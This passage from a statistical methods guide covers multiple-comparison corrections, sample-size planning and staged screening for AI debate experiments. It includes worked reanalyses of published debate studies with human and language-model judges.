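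Simmons and colleagues propose disclosure as the remedy. They say researchers should decide before collecting data when they will stop, and should report every measure and condition. Researchers who exclude observations or add control variables should also report the result without those changes. In a debate experiment, the team would also report every prompt and filter it tried. Disclosure gives readers a rough value for *m*, though it does not lower the false-positive rate.

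### Counting the tests in the COVID-19 study

In the COVID-19 experiment of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, 68 people judged 121 claims about the disease with help from GPT-4o. Half of them held mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half were sceptical, for example of vaccines and masks. Judges were right after 70.1% of 448 debates and 60.0% of 448 consultancies. The text on the human judges contains 31 p-values:

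| What the tests compare | Tests | p below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy, for all judges and each belief group | 3 | 2 |
| Correlation between verdicts and the truth | 1 | 1 |
| How often judges moved between right and wrong answers | 5 | 4 |
| Gains in confidence after particular kinds of move | 2 | 2 |
| Shifts of confidence towards the truth, by group and protocol | 4 | 2 |
| How many judges changed their answer or moved towards the truth | 4 | 3 |
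| Accuracy, harmful changes and helpful changes, in three bands of initial confidence | 9 | 5 |
| Effect of prior belief, in three regression models | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 31 | 19 |

The paper reports two more p-values as exactly 0.05. The experiments with model judges add about 17 tests, 12 of which check whether a model agrees with the human judges more often than chance. Neither the main text nor the appendices on methods and additional results mention a correction for multiple tests.

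If debate and consultancy were equal and the 31 tests were independent, about 1.6 of them would be significant by chance, and there would be an 80% chance of at least one. The paper has 19 significant results, 13 with p-values below 0.01, so the number of tests cannot by itself explain the pattern. But the tests all reuse the same 896 sessions, so if the consultancy judges had been unlucky, many of the comparisons would have favoured debate together. The 19 results are therefore much weaker evidence than 19 separate experiments would be.

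Most of the evidence comes from the headline comparison of accuracy. A standard calculation from the session counts gives p = 0.0016. If all 31 tests were independent and their null hypotheses true, at least one p-value would be that small only about 5% of the time, so the result holds up fairly well after accounting for the number of tests. It is more sensitive to clustering, because each judge and each claim appears in many sessions. If clustering raised the variance by half, p would be about 0.01, and 31 such tests would produce a p-value that small about a quarter of the time. Correcting for all 31 tests may be too strict for the headline comparison, since accuracy is the obvious main outcome and the team would probably have tested it anyway.

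The count matters more for claims about subgroups. Debate's lead over consultancy was 15.2 points among mainstream judges (p < 0.01) and 4.7 points among sceptical ones (p = 0.2). (A figure caption gives p < 0.01 for the sceptical judges too, but the session counts imply about 0.3.) The paper concludes that debate helps mainstream judges most, but a significant result in one group and a nonsignificant result in the other do not show that the groups differ. The paper's direct test of that difference gives p = 0.13.

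Debate raised judges' accuracy about seven points above their first guesses in both groups. Consultancy lowered the accuracy of mainstream judges by 7.5 points and raised that of sceptical judges by 5. Debate therefore appears to help the two groups by different amounts only because their consultancy baselines differ, and that difference could be a real effect of consultancy or partly due to chance.

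The researchers could also have made some analysis choices differently. The paper divides initial confidence at 40% and 70%, and other cut-offs would have moved sessions between the bands. Debate's lead in accuracy in the middle band has a p-value of 0.05, so moving a few sessions could change whether it counts as significant. Two of the regression models control for different variables, political stance for consultancy and type of residence for debate. The team chose these variables partly by stepwise selection, which keeps the variables that best fit the data. Nothing in those models was significant, so this choice did not produce a finding.

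How the judges were selected is a bigger concern than any of the p-values. All 68 judges took part in consultancies, and the team then picked 51 of them to judge debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The judges in the debate arm were therefore more careful and had already had practice. Their first guesses were only slightly more accurate than those in the consultancy arm (63.2% against 61.4%), which suggests similar background knowledge but is little evidence of how well they would weigh an argument. Correcting for multiple tests would not remove these differences. Comparing the debates only with the same 51 people's consultancies would remove the effect of selection, but not that of practice.

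### The average gain and the best gain

The disagreement-resolution team compared its collaborative protocol with debate in 12 conditions, which combined two pairs of expert models, three sets of difficult questions and two judge models. Average accuracy was 62.1% with the collaborative protocol and 49.2% with debate, a gain of 12.9 points. The paper also reports gains of up to 27.5 points, but that figure comes from a single condition, in which a small model, Gemma-3-4B, judged arguments by GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking on 101 graduate-level science questions.

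The new protocol was ahead in ten of the 12 conditions, and in eight of them the 95% interval for the gain excluded zero. The paper mentions no correction for multiple testing here either. If the protocol were useless, 12 independent tests would have a 46% chance of producing at least one false positive, but on average they would produce only 0.3 in the protocol's favour, far too few for the number of tests to explain all eight.

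Fewer than 12 of the results are independent, however, because both judges decided the same questions. Under the new protocol, the two expert models nearly always ended up agreeing, and the judge GPT-4o-mini accepted their shared answer in all but two of 607 cases. As a result, the two judges' accuracies on the same questions never differ by more than 3.7 points.

The 27.5-point gain is the highest of 12 noisy estimates. The standard error of the gain in one condition is probably between four and seven points, depending on how much using the same questions for both protocols reduces the noise. Even if the true gain were 12.9 points in every condition, the highest of the 12 measured gains would average 19 to 24 points. So picking the highest result could explain much of the gap between 12.9 and 27.5.

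Some of the variation in gains is probably real, because the gains differ greatly between the two pairs of expert models. They average 21.3 points for GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking and 4.3 points for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Within the first pair, five of the six gains lie between 20.5 and 27.5 points, a range that chance could easily produce. If someone repeated the best condition with new questions, a gain in the low twenties would be a better guess than 27.5. For a new pair of models, even the overall average of 12.9 points is an uncertain guess, because it combines two pairs with very different results.

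A second analysis in the paper shows how much the result for a single condition can change. The team dropped questions at random until each model in a pair was initially right about half the time. The largest gain rose from 27.5 to 31.9 points. With the same judge and pair of models, the gain on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test, fell from 21.2 to 8.1 points. The protocol stayed ahead in 11 of the 12 conditions, but this is not a replication because the remaining questions all came from the original set.

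Excluded sessions seem to matter less. In one condition, the team reports leaving out six of 72 debates and one of 72 disagreement resolutions because they failed to finish. The gain from disagreement resolution over debate in that condition was 24.5 points. It would still have been about 19 points if all six debates had ended in a correct verdict and the missing disagreement resolution in a wrong one.

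The choice between the average and the best figure matters most to a team planning a follow-up, because it changes the required sample size. By the unpaired formula, detecting a true gain of 27.5 points takes 46 judgments per arm, while detecting a gain of 12.9 points takes 229.

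## Correcting for many tests and what it costs in sample size

A team that has counted its tests can reduce false positives by lowering the p-value threshold for significance. How far to lower it depends on the correction method and on how many tests the team treats as one family.

### Choosing the family

Tests belong in one family when a significant result in any of them would support the same claim. If a team tries 20 variants and will announce whichever one beats consultancy, a false positive in any of the 20 tests would lead to an announcement, so all 20 belong in one family. A test of whether debates take longer than consultancies supports a different claim, so the team can leave it out.

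Some claims need several tests but no correction. Suppose a team will recommend debate only if it beats consultancy on all four of its tasks. If debate is useless on one of them, the recommendation requires a false positive on that task, which happens at most 5% of the time. But requiring all four results lowers power. If debate is better on all four tasks, and the tests are independent with 80% power each, the team has only a 41% chance of detecting all four differences.

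The choice of family can decide whether a result is significant. In their experiments with model judges, Carro and colleagues defined one family for each research question. The family on whether larger panels of judges do better had 14 tests. Its second-lowest p-value, which would have been significant on its own, rose from 0.018 to 0.24 after correction. A team should write down the family before collecting data, because a team that picks it after seeing the p-values can often find one that gives the answer it wants.

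### Three corrections on the same five p-values

Suppose a team compares five variants with a baseline and gets p-values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.020, 0.041 and 0.30. Without correction, the first four are significant.

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the significance level by the number of tests. With five tests, a p-value must be at most 0.05/5 = 0.01 to be significant, and only 0.004 meets that threshold. The chance of at least one false positive is then at most the sum of the chances for each test, 5 × 0.01 = 0.05, whether or not the tests are independent.

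*Holm's method* starts with the lowest p-value and relaxes the threshold after each success:

1. Compare 0.004 with 0.05/5 = 0.01. It passes.
2. Compare 0.011 with 0.05/4 = 0.0125. It passes.
3. Compare 0.020 with 0.05/3 = 0.0167. It fails, so the team stops, and the remaining p-values fail too.

Holm's method can safely relax the threshold because it tests the p-values from smallest to largest. Suppose three of the five variants are useless. At most two variants, the ones that work, can pass before the method reaches the first useless one, so the threshold for that one is at most 0.05/3. The chance that any of the three useless variants has a p-value that low is at most 3 × 0.05/3, or 5%. Holm's method therefore gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni, and it never finds fewer results.

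The *Benjamini-Hochberg procedure*, which Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995, controls the false discovery rate. The team ranks the p-values from lowest to highest, compares the one at rank *i* with a threshold of 0.05 × *i*/5, and finds the highest rank where the p-value is at or below its threshold. Every p-value up to that rank is significant, even one above its own threshold. Here that rank is the third, because the third p-value, 0.020, is below 0.03 but the fourth, 0.041, is above 0.04.

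The thresholds come from an estimate of the share of findings that are false. If the team accepts every p-value up to 0.020 and all five variants are useless, it should expect 5 × 0.020 = 0.1 false positives. Three results meet that cutoff, so the team estimates that about 3% of its findings are false. Raising the cutoff to 0.041 gives four findings and 0.205 expected false positives, or 5.1%, which is just above the 5% limit.

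| p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.010, passes | 0.010, passes | 0.010, passes |
| 0.011 | 0.010, fails | 0.0125, passes | 0.020, passes |
| 0.020 | 0.010, fails | 0.0167, fails | 0.030, passes |
| 0.041 | 0.010, fails | not tested | 0.040, fails |
| 0.30 | 0.010, fails | not tested | 0.050, fails |

Papers often report *adjusted* p-values, which readers can compare with 0.05 directly. Holm's method multiplies the lowest p-value by five, the next by four, and so on, which gives 0.020, 0.044, 0.060, 0.082 and 0.30. If a product is lower than the one before it, the higher value replaces it, so several tests can have the same adjusted p-value.

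Bonferroni and Holm control the family-wise error rate. They suit a claim that one false positive would undermine, such as a recommendation to train a model with a particular protocol. Benjamini-Hochberg suits a team that will retest whatever passes, because a few false leads then require only some extra judgments. Its guarantee covers independent tests and many kinds of positively correlated ones, probably including tests of variants against a shared baseline.

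The false discovery rate is easier to manipulate. Suppose the team adds five comparisons that are bound to succeed, such as comparing debate with a judge who sees no arguments. Their p-values take the first five ranks, and the variant with a p-value of 0.041 moves to rank nine of ten, where the threshold is 0.045. That variant is now significant, although nothing about it has changed.

On real data the methods can differ less. *Sample size calculations for the experimental comparison of multiple algorithms* (Campelo and Wanner, 2019) compared a scheduling program with 21 versions of it that each lacked one or two components. It used Holm's method and found 12 significant differences. The same p-values would have given 14 without correction, 11 with Bonferroni and probably 13 with Benjamini-Hochberg. Most of the p-values were either tiny or well above 0.05, so correction changed few of the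 results.

### Shared baselines and shared questions

Bonferroni and Holm are valid however the tests are correlated, so they are stricter than necessary when the tests are positively correlated, which is always the case for comparisons that share a baseline.

*Dunnett's test*, which the statistician Charles Dunnett published in 1955, takes this into account. If the baseline and the variants have equally large arms, any two comparisons have a correlation of about 0.5. The test uses that figure to calculate how large the biggest difference would usually be if no variant worked. With five variants, a difference has to reach 2.51 standard errors, compared with 2.58 under Bonferroni and 1.96 without correction. With 20 variants, the threshold is 2.91 under Dunnett's test and 3.02 under Bonferroni. The gain is small but requires no extra data, so a team that plans to test variants only against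 one baseline has little reason not to use Dunnett's test.

Testing every variant on the same questions adds more correlation. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated evaluations of AI systems with fewer than 100 test items to see which corrections work best. Arawjo calls familiar choices such as Bonferroni overly conservative when conditions are strongly correlated. With 30 items or more, the Romano-Wolf procedure worked best in the simulations. It works down the list of results as Holm's method does, but estimates the correlations by repeatedly resampling the data. Those estimates become unstable with fewer than 30 items.

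For smaller samples, Arawjo recommends Shaffer's procedure, which uses logical relations between the hypotheses instead of correlations. If debate and consultancy differ, a third protocol can't be equal to both, so at most one of the other two null hypotheses can be true. For tests of all three pairs, the thresholds are therefore 0.05/3, 0.05 and 0.05, compared with 0.05/3, 0.05/2 and 0.05 for Holm's procedure. This helps only a team that compares the variants with one another. When every test is against the baseline, any combination of null hypotheses can be true, and Shaffer's procedure is the same as Holm's.

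### Partial pooling

All of these methods require stronger evidence without changing the estimates. *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* (Gelman, Hill and Yajima, 2009) proposes changing the estimates with a *multilevel model*, which treats the variants' true effects as draws from a common distribution. The model moves each estimate towards the average of all of them, which is called *partial pooling*.

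If the variants' true accuracies have standard deviation τ and each estimate has standard error *s*, the model multiplies each variant's estimated distance from the average by τ²/(τ² + *s*²). In the earlier example of 20 variants with 150 judgments each, *s* was about 3.5 points and τ was 2 points, so 24% of the distance remains. The top-scoring variant's estimated lead over the average shrinks from 7.6 points to 1.8, which matches its average true lead.

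A Bonferroni interval for the same variant would be 7.6 ± 10.7 points, while the multilevel interval is about 1.8 ± 3.4. Both include zero, so neither supports a claim that the variant is better than average, but the multilevel interval puts a much tighter limit on how much better it could be. Gelman and colleagues point out that pooling is most efficient when groups differ little, which is also when multiple comparisons cause the most trouble.

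The model estimates τ from the data, and that estimate is poor with only four or five variants. It also assumes that nobody had a reason beforehand to expect any particular variant to stand out. That is reasonable for 20 wordings of a judge's instructions. If 19 of the variants are wordings and one is a new protocol, it makes little sense to pull the new protocol's estimate towards those of the wordings. Partial pooling also doesn't guarantee that at most 5% of experiments will contain a false positive, so a team that needs that guarantee still needs a correction.

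### Whether to correct at all

The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman argued against correcting for multiple tests at all in *No Adjustments Are Needed for Multiple Comparisons* (1990). Correction protects against the possibility that chance explains every result in the family, and he thought scientists had little reason to start from that assumption. Reducing false positives also means missing more real effects, and he preferred following some false leads to missing real effects. Gelman and colleagues object more broadly to the paradigm behind these corrections, in which a method is judged by how often it rejects true null hypotheses.

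Rothman's worry about missed discoveries is justified when power is low. In the earlier example with 40 variants, four of which helped, a team with 50% power that made no correction averaged 2.0 true findings and 1.8 false ones. Bonferroni would cut the false findings to about 0.05 and the true ones to about 0.4, so the team would usually find nothing.

But Rothman's policy depends on someone following up the leads and on readers knowing how many there were. A reader who sees one winning variant with p = 0.03 can't tell that it was the best of 40. Most small changes to a debate protocol quite plausibly do almost nothing, so chance is a sensible starting assumption, perhaps more so than in epidemiology. If developers train a model using a useless variant, they may not discover the mistake for a long time.

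The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because one experiment can contain both kinds of test. A team can correct the few tests that its main claim depends on. It can then report the rest uncorrected, as leads to check, and say how many there were.

### The price in judgments

Correcting for multiple tests raises the number of standard errors that a difference must reach to be significant, so each arm needs more judgments to keep the same power. Detecting a difference between 74% and 84% with 80% power takes 257 judgments per arm for a single comparison. With five tests, the Bonferroni correction replaces the 1.96 in the sample-size formula with 2.58, which raises the squared term from 7.85 to 11.68 and the number of judgments per arm to 382.

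| Variants compared with one baseline | Judgments per arm, Bonferroni | Judgments per arm, Dunnett | All arms, Bonferroni | Power with Bonferroni at 257 per arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 257 | 257 | 514 | 80% |
| 5 | 382 | 367 | about 2,290 | 59% |
| 10 | 435 | 415 | about 4,790 | 50% |
| 20 | 488 | 460 | about 10,250 | 41% |

The number of judgments needed per arm grows slowly as variants are added, reaching only about 611 with 100 variants. Testing 20 variants takes many more judgments than testing one mostly because of the 19 additional arms, which multiply the total by 10.5, while the correction multiplies it by 1.9. The total of 10,250 judgments is about 25 times what the New York team collected in roughly half a year, and it still assumes that judgments are independent.

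Dividing judgments unequally between the baseline and the variants reduces the total sample size far more than a better correction does. The baseline appears in all 20 comparisons, so extra baseline judgments make every comparison more precise. A common rule multiplies the number of judgments per variant by the square root of the number of variants, here about 4.5, to get the number for the baseline. With about 1,185 judgments for the baseline and 265 for each variant, every comparison still has 80% power under Bonferroni, and the total falls to about 6,500.

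Comparing each arm only with the baseline also helps. Campelo and Wanner recommend this wherever possible, because testing every pair requires many more tests. With 21 arms, testing every pair means 210 tests instead of 20, and detecting a ten-point difference then takes about 667 judgments per arm. Arawjo gives the example of a full grid of eight models and five prompts, which has 780 pairs.

Campelo and Wanner suggest another way for teams that use Holm's method to reduce the sample size. The method applies the strictest threshold only to the lowest p-value, so a team can plan for 80% power on average across its tests. For 20 variants, that takes about 425 judgments per arm instead of 488. But the calculation assumes that every variant has the ten-point effect. If only one of the 20 works, its p-value has to pass the strictest threshold, and the team needs all 488. A team that expects most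 of its variants to fail should therefore use the Bonferroni threshold to calculate its sample size, even though it will analyse the results with Holm's method.

Planning for Benjamini-Hochberg involves the same guess. If ten of the 20 variants help and the team detects eight of them, the threshold is about 0.02, and 328 judgments per arm are enough. If only one helps, the threshold is the same as Bonferroni's.

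### Whether an effect differs between judges

Many questions about debate concern *interactions*, which are differences between differences. One example is whether debate helps trained judges more than untrained ones. Testing for an interaction takes about four times as many judgments in total as testing for a simple difference of the same size.

Suppose a team has *N* judgments, each with variance σ². In a simple comparison, each arm gets *N*/2 of them, and the variance of the difference is 2σ²/(*N*/2) = 4σ²/*N*. To test the interaction, the team divides the judgments equally among four cells (debate and consultancy, each with trained and untrained judges). The interaction is the difference between the gain from debate with trained judges and the gain with untrained judges, so the variances of the four cell means add up to 4σ²/(*N*/4) = 16σ²/*N*. Matching the precision of the simple comparison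 takes four times as many judgments.

For example, suppose consultancy gives 74% accuracy in both groups, and debate raises this to 84% for trained judges but does nothing for untrained ones. Detecting the ten-point interaction takes 559 judgments per cell, or 2,236 in all, compared with 514 for the simple comparison. (The ratio is slightly above four because judgments vary more at 74% than at 84%.)

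Interactions are often smaller than the effects they modify. If debate adds ten points for trained judges and five for untrained ones, the interaction is five points, and detecting it takes about 8,600 judgments, nearly 17 times as many as the simple comparison. An experiment just large enough to show that debate works has little chance of showing which judges it helps most. Interaction tests that support the same claim should also be corrected together as one family, which increases the required sample size further.

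### A corrected experiment with 507 people

The human experiment by Carro and colleagues has several of these problems. It is a useful example because they planned the sample size, applied Holm's method throughout, and published enough detail for readers to check the results.

Participants recruited online first chose between two opposing statements about a general topic, such as whether anyone has ever built reliable supersonic aircraft. Their answers sorted them into groups with correct or false prior beliefs. They then chose between two narrower statements, for example that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it only funded research and gave up. After rating their confidence, most read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with at most 100 words per turn. Those in consultancy instead questioned a single copy for three rounds.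 Everyone then answered again.

The five protocols were consultancy, ordinary debate, debate followed by a question on a related subtopic, debate followed by discussion among people, and debate followed by discussion between one person and two language models. Each participant judged only once, so no judge's habits could affect more than one data point. The team recruited about 690 people and kept 507, after dropping those who failed an attention check or finished too quickly and removing some at random to balance the belief groups.

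#### What the power analysis covered

The team based its minimum of 200 people on an assumed medium-sized interaction between protocol and prior belief, *f* = 0.25. *f* is the standard deviation of the cell averages due to the interaction, divided by the standard deviation of individual outcomes. For right-or-wrong answers near 50% accuracy, individual outcomes have a standard deviation of 0.5, so an *f* of 0.25 means the ten cells' accuracies typically differ by about 12 points from what the separate effects of protocol and belief group would predict.

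That is a very large interaction. The two belief groups deviate in opposite directions, so the accuracy gap between them would have to vary across protocols with a standard deviation of about 25 points. The gap might be near zero under some protocols and 50 points under others. In the results, people with correct prior beliefs finished 23 to 29 points ahead under every protocol.

The paper's main conclusions rest on two other kinds of test, which the calculation didn't cover. The first compares the same people's answers before and after a single protocol. With the 92 people in the debate arm, this test has 80% power to detect a gain of about 14 points without correction, or nearly 19 points under a Bonferroni threshold for ten tests. The second compares debate with consultancy. With 92 people in the debate arm and 80 in the consultancy arm, it has 80% power only to detect a difference in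 final accuracy of about 21 points or more.

#### What changed after each protocol

| Protocol | Judges or groups | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in points | Holm-adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 judges | 51.3% | 48.8% | −2.5 | 1.0 |
| Debate | 92 judges | 41.3% | 57.6% | +16.3 | 0.028 |
| Debate, related subtopic | 89 judges | 50.6% | 58.4% | +7.9 | 1.0 (against chance) |
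| Debate, before discussion among people | 127 judges | 52.0% | 63.0% | +11.0 | 0.118 |
| Debate, before discussion with models | 105 judges | 50.5% | 54.3% | +3.8 | 1.0 |
| Majority vote | 72 groups | 43.1% | 62.5% | +19.4 | 0.028 |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 72 groups | 45.8% | 65.3% | +19.4 | 0.028 |

The five protocols' samples add up to 493 people, and the paper doesn't explain the other 14. Discussion after the debate made almost no difference to accuracy. Confidence rose by about ten points after debate and by 16 points after consultancy, although accuracy did not rise after consultancy.

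In the debate arm, 19 people switched from the wrong statement to the right one and four switched the other way. An exact test on those counts gives p = 0.003. The result remained significant after Holm's correction for multiple tests, which raised the p-value to 0.028. However, the group started well below 50%, and its final accuracy of 57.6% is not significantly better than guessing (p is about 0.14).

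The three results with p = 0.028 are not three separate confirmations. Carro and colleagues formed the voting groups after the experiment, from people in the debate and discussion arms who had read the same debate. The 216 people who were grouped had improved individually by 13 points. Based on the published counts, the other 108 had improved by only about five, so some of the apparent benefit of voting may come from who was grouped.

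#### The gain that did not survive

Among the people who would later discuss the question with others, 21 switched to the right statement after the debate and seven switched away from it. An ordinary test gives p = 0.013, but the corrected value was 0.118. Whether the gain counts as significant depends on the family, the set of tests that are corrected together. Carro and colleagues corrected within and across protocols but did not say how many tests this involved. If the family contained only the three arms where people answered the same question before and after a debate, Holm's method would give p = 0.025.

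Those three arms measured nearly the same thing, since people in each read a debate alone and answered again before any discussion. Correcting their results as if they were three separate tests wastes information. Together the arms cover 324 people, whose accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. Of these, 58 switched to the right statement and 25 switched away from it (p = 0.0003). Pooling the arms after seeing the results is a choice that the data could have influenced, but the paper treats these answers as independent and pools some of them for other analyses.

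The pooled gain of ten points is also a better estimate than the published 16.3, which is the largest gain among the three arms. Chance could easily produce differences this large between the arms (p is about 0.2). Partial pooling would lower the 16.3 to about 12, though three arms give only a rough estimate of how much the true gains vary.

#### Debate against consultancy

The paper's first finding is "Debate improves accuracy, whereas consultancy does not." The evidence is a significant change in accuracy with debate and a nonsignificant change with consultancy. Andrew Gelman and Hal Stern explained in *The Difference Between "Significant" and "Not Significant" Is Not Itself Statistically Significant* (2006) why such results don't show that the two changes differ. Each p-value compares one change with zero, not with the other change.

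In the experiment, for example, the gain in the debate arm was significant and the gain before discussion among people was not, although both groups had done the same thing. The gains differ by 5.3 points, with a standard error of 6.4, so the difference is not significant (p ≈ 0.4).

The paper mentions direct tests between protocols at the start of its results for human judges, but it prints no such test of debate against consultancy for them. The counts allow several:

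| Comparison | Debate's lead | 95% interval | Approximate p, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 8.9 points | −6 to 24 | 0.25 |
| Change in accuracy | 18.8 points | 2 to 36 | 0.03 |
| Final accuracy, adjusted for first answers | 12.2 points | −1 to 26 | 0.08 |

The first two rows differ because the consultancy group started ten points ahead of the debate group, in part because 60% of its members had correct prior beliefs, compared with 51% in the debate group. Comparing each group's change from its starting point adds those ten points to debate's result. The adjusted comparison, which gives people who started right and people who started wrong equal weight in both groups, is probably the fairest, but a team would have to commit to it in advance. None of the three p-values would remain significant after correction for even one other test of similar strength.

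Unexpectedly, debate's advantage seems to have come from helping people keep right answers rather than correct wrong ones. Among people who started with the right answer, 89% kept it after debate but only 56% after consultancy. Among those who started with the wrong answer, 35% switched to the right one after debate and 41% after consultancy. This pattern comes from a reanalysis of subgroups, so a new experiment would have to test it.

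The comparison also depends on how people ended up in each arm. Carro and colleagues describe randomly assigning people to subtopics but not to protocols, and average pay ranged from about £10 to £20 an hour across the five experiments, so the arms may have attracted different people. A randomised experiment with only these two arms would need about 385 judges in each to have 80% power to detect a rise from 50% to 60%. That total of 770 is slightly more than the team recruited for all five protocols.

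## Testing many variants in stages

Few teams can afford several hundred human judgments for every idea they have. But a team can spend a little on each variant, drop most of them, and save its large samples for the few that remain:

1. Screen every variant on a small sample and rank the variants by accuracy.
2. Put the best few on a short list.
3. Write down exactly how the next experiment will run and how the team will analyse it.
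4. Confirm the short list against the baseline, using questions and judges that played no part in the screen.

The screen needs no significance test, because a useless variant that gets through wastes only the judgments used to test it again in the confirmation stage. The correction for multiple tests then has to cover only the short list, however many variants the team screened. This works because the confirmation data are new, so any luck that helped a variant make the list doesn't carry over to its confirmation results.

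### An example with 24 variants

Suppose consultancy gives 74% accuracy, 23 of the 24 variants also give 74%, and one gives 84%. With a Bonferroni correction and 80% power, testing all 24 against consultancy requires 503 human judgments per arm, or about 12,575 in all. Confirming a short list of three requires 343 per arm, or about 1,370 for the three variants and the baseline.

The screen adds to that cost, and it can also lead the team to drop the helpful variant. This happens if at least three of the 23 useless variants score higher by chance. The table shows how often this happens and the chance that the helpful variant passes both stages.

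| Screening judgments per variant | Helpful variant dropped | Found in the end | Judgments in both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 53% | 37% | about 1,970 |
| 50 | 33% | 54% | about 2,570 |
| 100 | 12% | 70% | about 3,770 |
| 200 | 1% | 79% | about 6,170 |

If the screening stage is very small, the team loses most of the benefit of having 24 ideas. With 25 judgments per variant, the team is more likely to discard the good idea than to keep it, and it won't discover the mistake in later experiments.

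To have an 80% chance of finding the helpful variant overall, the team could screen with 100 judgments per variant and raise the confirmation stage to 453 per arm. This would take about 4,200 judgments, a third of what testing every variant in a single stage would take. That comparison overstates the saving a little, because the single-stage experiment could use fewer judgments with a larger baseline arm. If both designs use a larger baseline arm, the single-stage experiment needs about 7,700 judgments and the two-stage one about 4,000.

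A longer short list also makes the team less likely to drop a good variant. If the team screens with 100 judgments per variant and confirms five variants instead of three, it drops the helpful one about 5% of the time instead of 12%, but needs about 920 more judgments. If the helpful variant adds only five points, the same screen with a short list of three drops it about half the time.

The team should not pool the screening data with the confirmation data. When 24 variants are equally good and each gets 100 judgments, the top three score about seven points too high on average. Pooling those results with 343 new judgments per variant would still leave the estimates about 1.5 points too high.

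### Screening with model judges

Screening 24 variants with human judges still takes thousands of judgments, so a team will want to screen with language models instead. Model verdicts cost so little that the team can collect enough of them to make sampling error small. But model judges may prefer different variants from the ones that help people.

Even if the team has enough model verdicts to know each variant's accuracy with model judges exactly, its short list can miss the variant that is best for people. How often this happens depends on the correlation, across variants, between accuracy with model judges and accuracy with human judges. If both kinds of accuracy are roughly normally distributed and their correlation is 0.8, a short list of three will miss the best variant about 28% of the time. At a correlation of 0.5, it will miss that variant about 57% of the time.

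#### People and models in the same experiment

Carro and colleagues also tested language models on the statements they had used with people. The models, which are weaker than the model that wrote the debates, had mixed results:

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, ordinary debate arm | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
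| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 0.068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

A team that kept only protocols that improved its judge's accuracy would have kept debate if it screened with GPT-5.2 and dropped it if it screened with Claude Sonnet 4. The prompt also matters. In another condition, the researchers told each model to start from a true or a false belief about the general topic, to imitate the human judges' prior beliefs. With that prompt, GPT-4o gained seven points from debate, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained ten, and GPT-5.2 gained only one.

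Those instructions didn't make the models behave much like people. Claude Sonnet 4 tended to move further towards its starting belief. After debate, its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% when it started from a true belief and fell from 13% to 8% when it started from a false one. Carro and colleagues note that their prompt told the models both to answer from an assigned perspective and to change their minds if the arguments were good enough, so some of the results may reflect how models handle conflicting instructions.

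They suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The models' training data probably included the relevant facts, whereas most of the people had not come across them. If this is right, a hidden-text task such as QuALITY is better for screening with models, because model judges then depend on the debaters for information as much as human judges do.

The experiment is less discouraging for screens that only rank protocols. Claude Sonnet 4 became less accurate after both debate and consultancy but, like people, it finished slightly higher after debate (79.0% against 76.6%). The model's difference was not significant, so this is weak evidence that the ranking is the same for the model as for people. Weighting votes by confidence was the best group method for people, and it also gave the highest accuracy of the methods tested on panels of three copies of Claude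 Sonnet 4.

Screening group discussion on models first could have misled a team, because discussion hardly changed people's accuracy but the model results varied by panel. Accuracy fell from 49% to 44% for panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 that had to reach agreement, and rose from 58% to 64% for mixed panels of seven models. A team could have concluded that discussion is harmful or helpful depending on which panel it used.

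#### How Khan and colleagues divided the work

Khan and colleagues ran something close to a staged experiment in late 2023 and early 2024. They used model judges, mainly GPT-4-Turbo, to tune the debaters' prompts, the sampling temperature and the number of candidate arguments. For the final comparison of 20 debaters, they used a Swiss-style tournament, in which each debater meets opponents with similar records. This took 40 pairings of 291 questions each, instead of the 190 pairings in a full round-robin. They then measured judge accuracy on 400 different questions.

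They chose prompts by how often a debater won, not by judge accuracy. Models assigned the wrong answer sometimes conceded, which made the judge's task trivial and raised accuracy without making debate more useful. A team that screens on accuracy alone could select variants in which debaters argue poorly for the wrong answer.

Khan and colleagues then ran seven pilot experiments with human judges over five weeks, using batches of 16 or 32 questions and collecting 2,362 judgments. They tested a stronger debater model, a prompt that encouraged more direct conflict, a step in which a critic helps the debater revise, and several argument lengths. They first made the total length of debates and consultancies equal in the sixth pilot, to rule out the possibility that debate was winning because its transcripts were longer.

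For the final test, 21 people judged 47 new questions over four weeks, giving 953 judgments across four protocols. Debate beat consultancy both when judges read a finished transcript (p = 0.001) and when they could question the models (p = 0.048). The second result is fragile. Each question had about five judgments per protocol, and if the test treated them as independent, clustering that raised the variance by 2% would push p above 0.05.

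The final test used new questions but the same judges as the pilots, so it confirms the finding for new questions more than for new judges. The pilots used over twice as many human judgments as the final test. That split may have been sensible, since debate won every pilot that included consultancy and the team was still discovering basic problems such as unequal length.

The model judges' results were sometimes misleading. Letting the judge question the debaters lowered accuracy for model judges but didn't change it for human judges. Model judges also favored longer arguments, so a variant could win a model screen just by producing more words. To prevent this, the team rejected arguments outside a strict word range. Model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds, but the team kept three so that debaters could answer criticism and human judges could ask two sets of questions.

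A follow-up with 32 questions used human judges to compare two weaker debaters. Model judges had rated them 139 Elo points apart, so the stronger one should win about 69% of their debates. Human judges were about equally accurate with either debater. Khan and colleagues took this as a sign that different things persuade people and models. However, the 519 judgments were split between two debaters and two protocols, so the follow-up could have missed a moderate difference by chance.

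#### Checking the assumption

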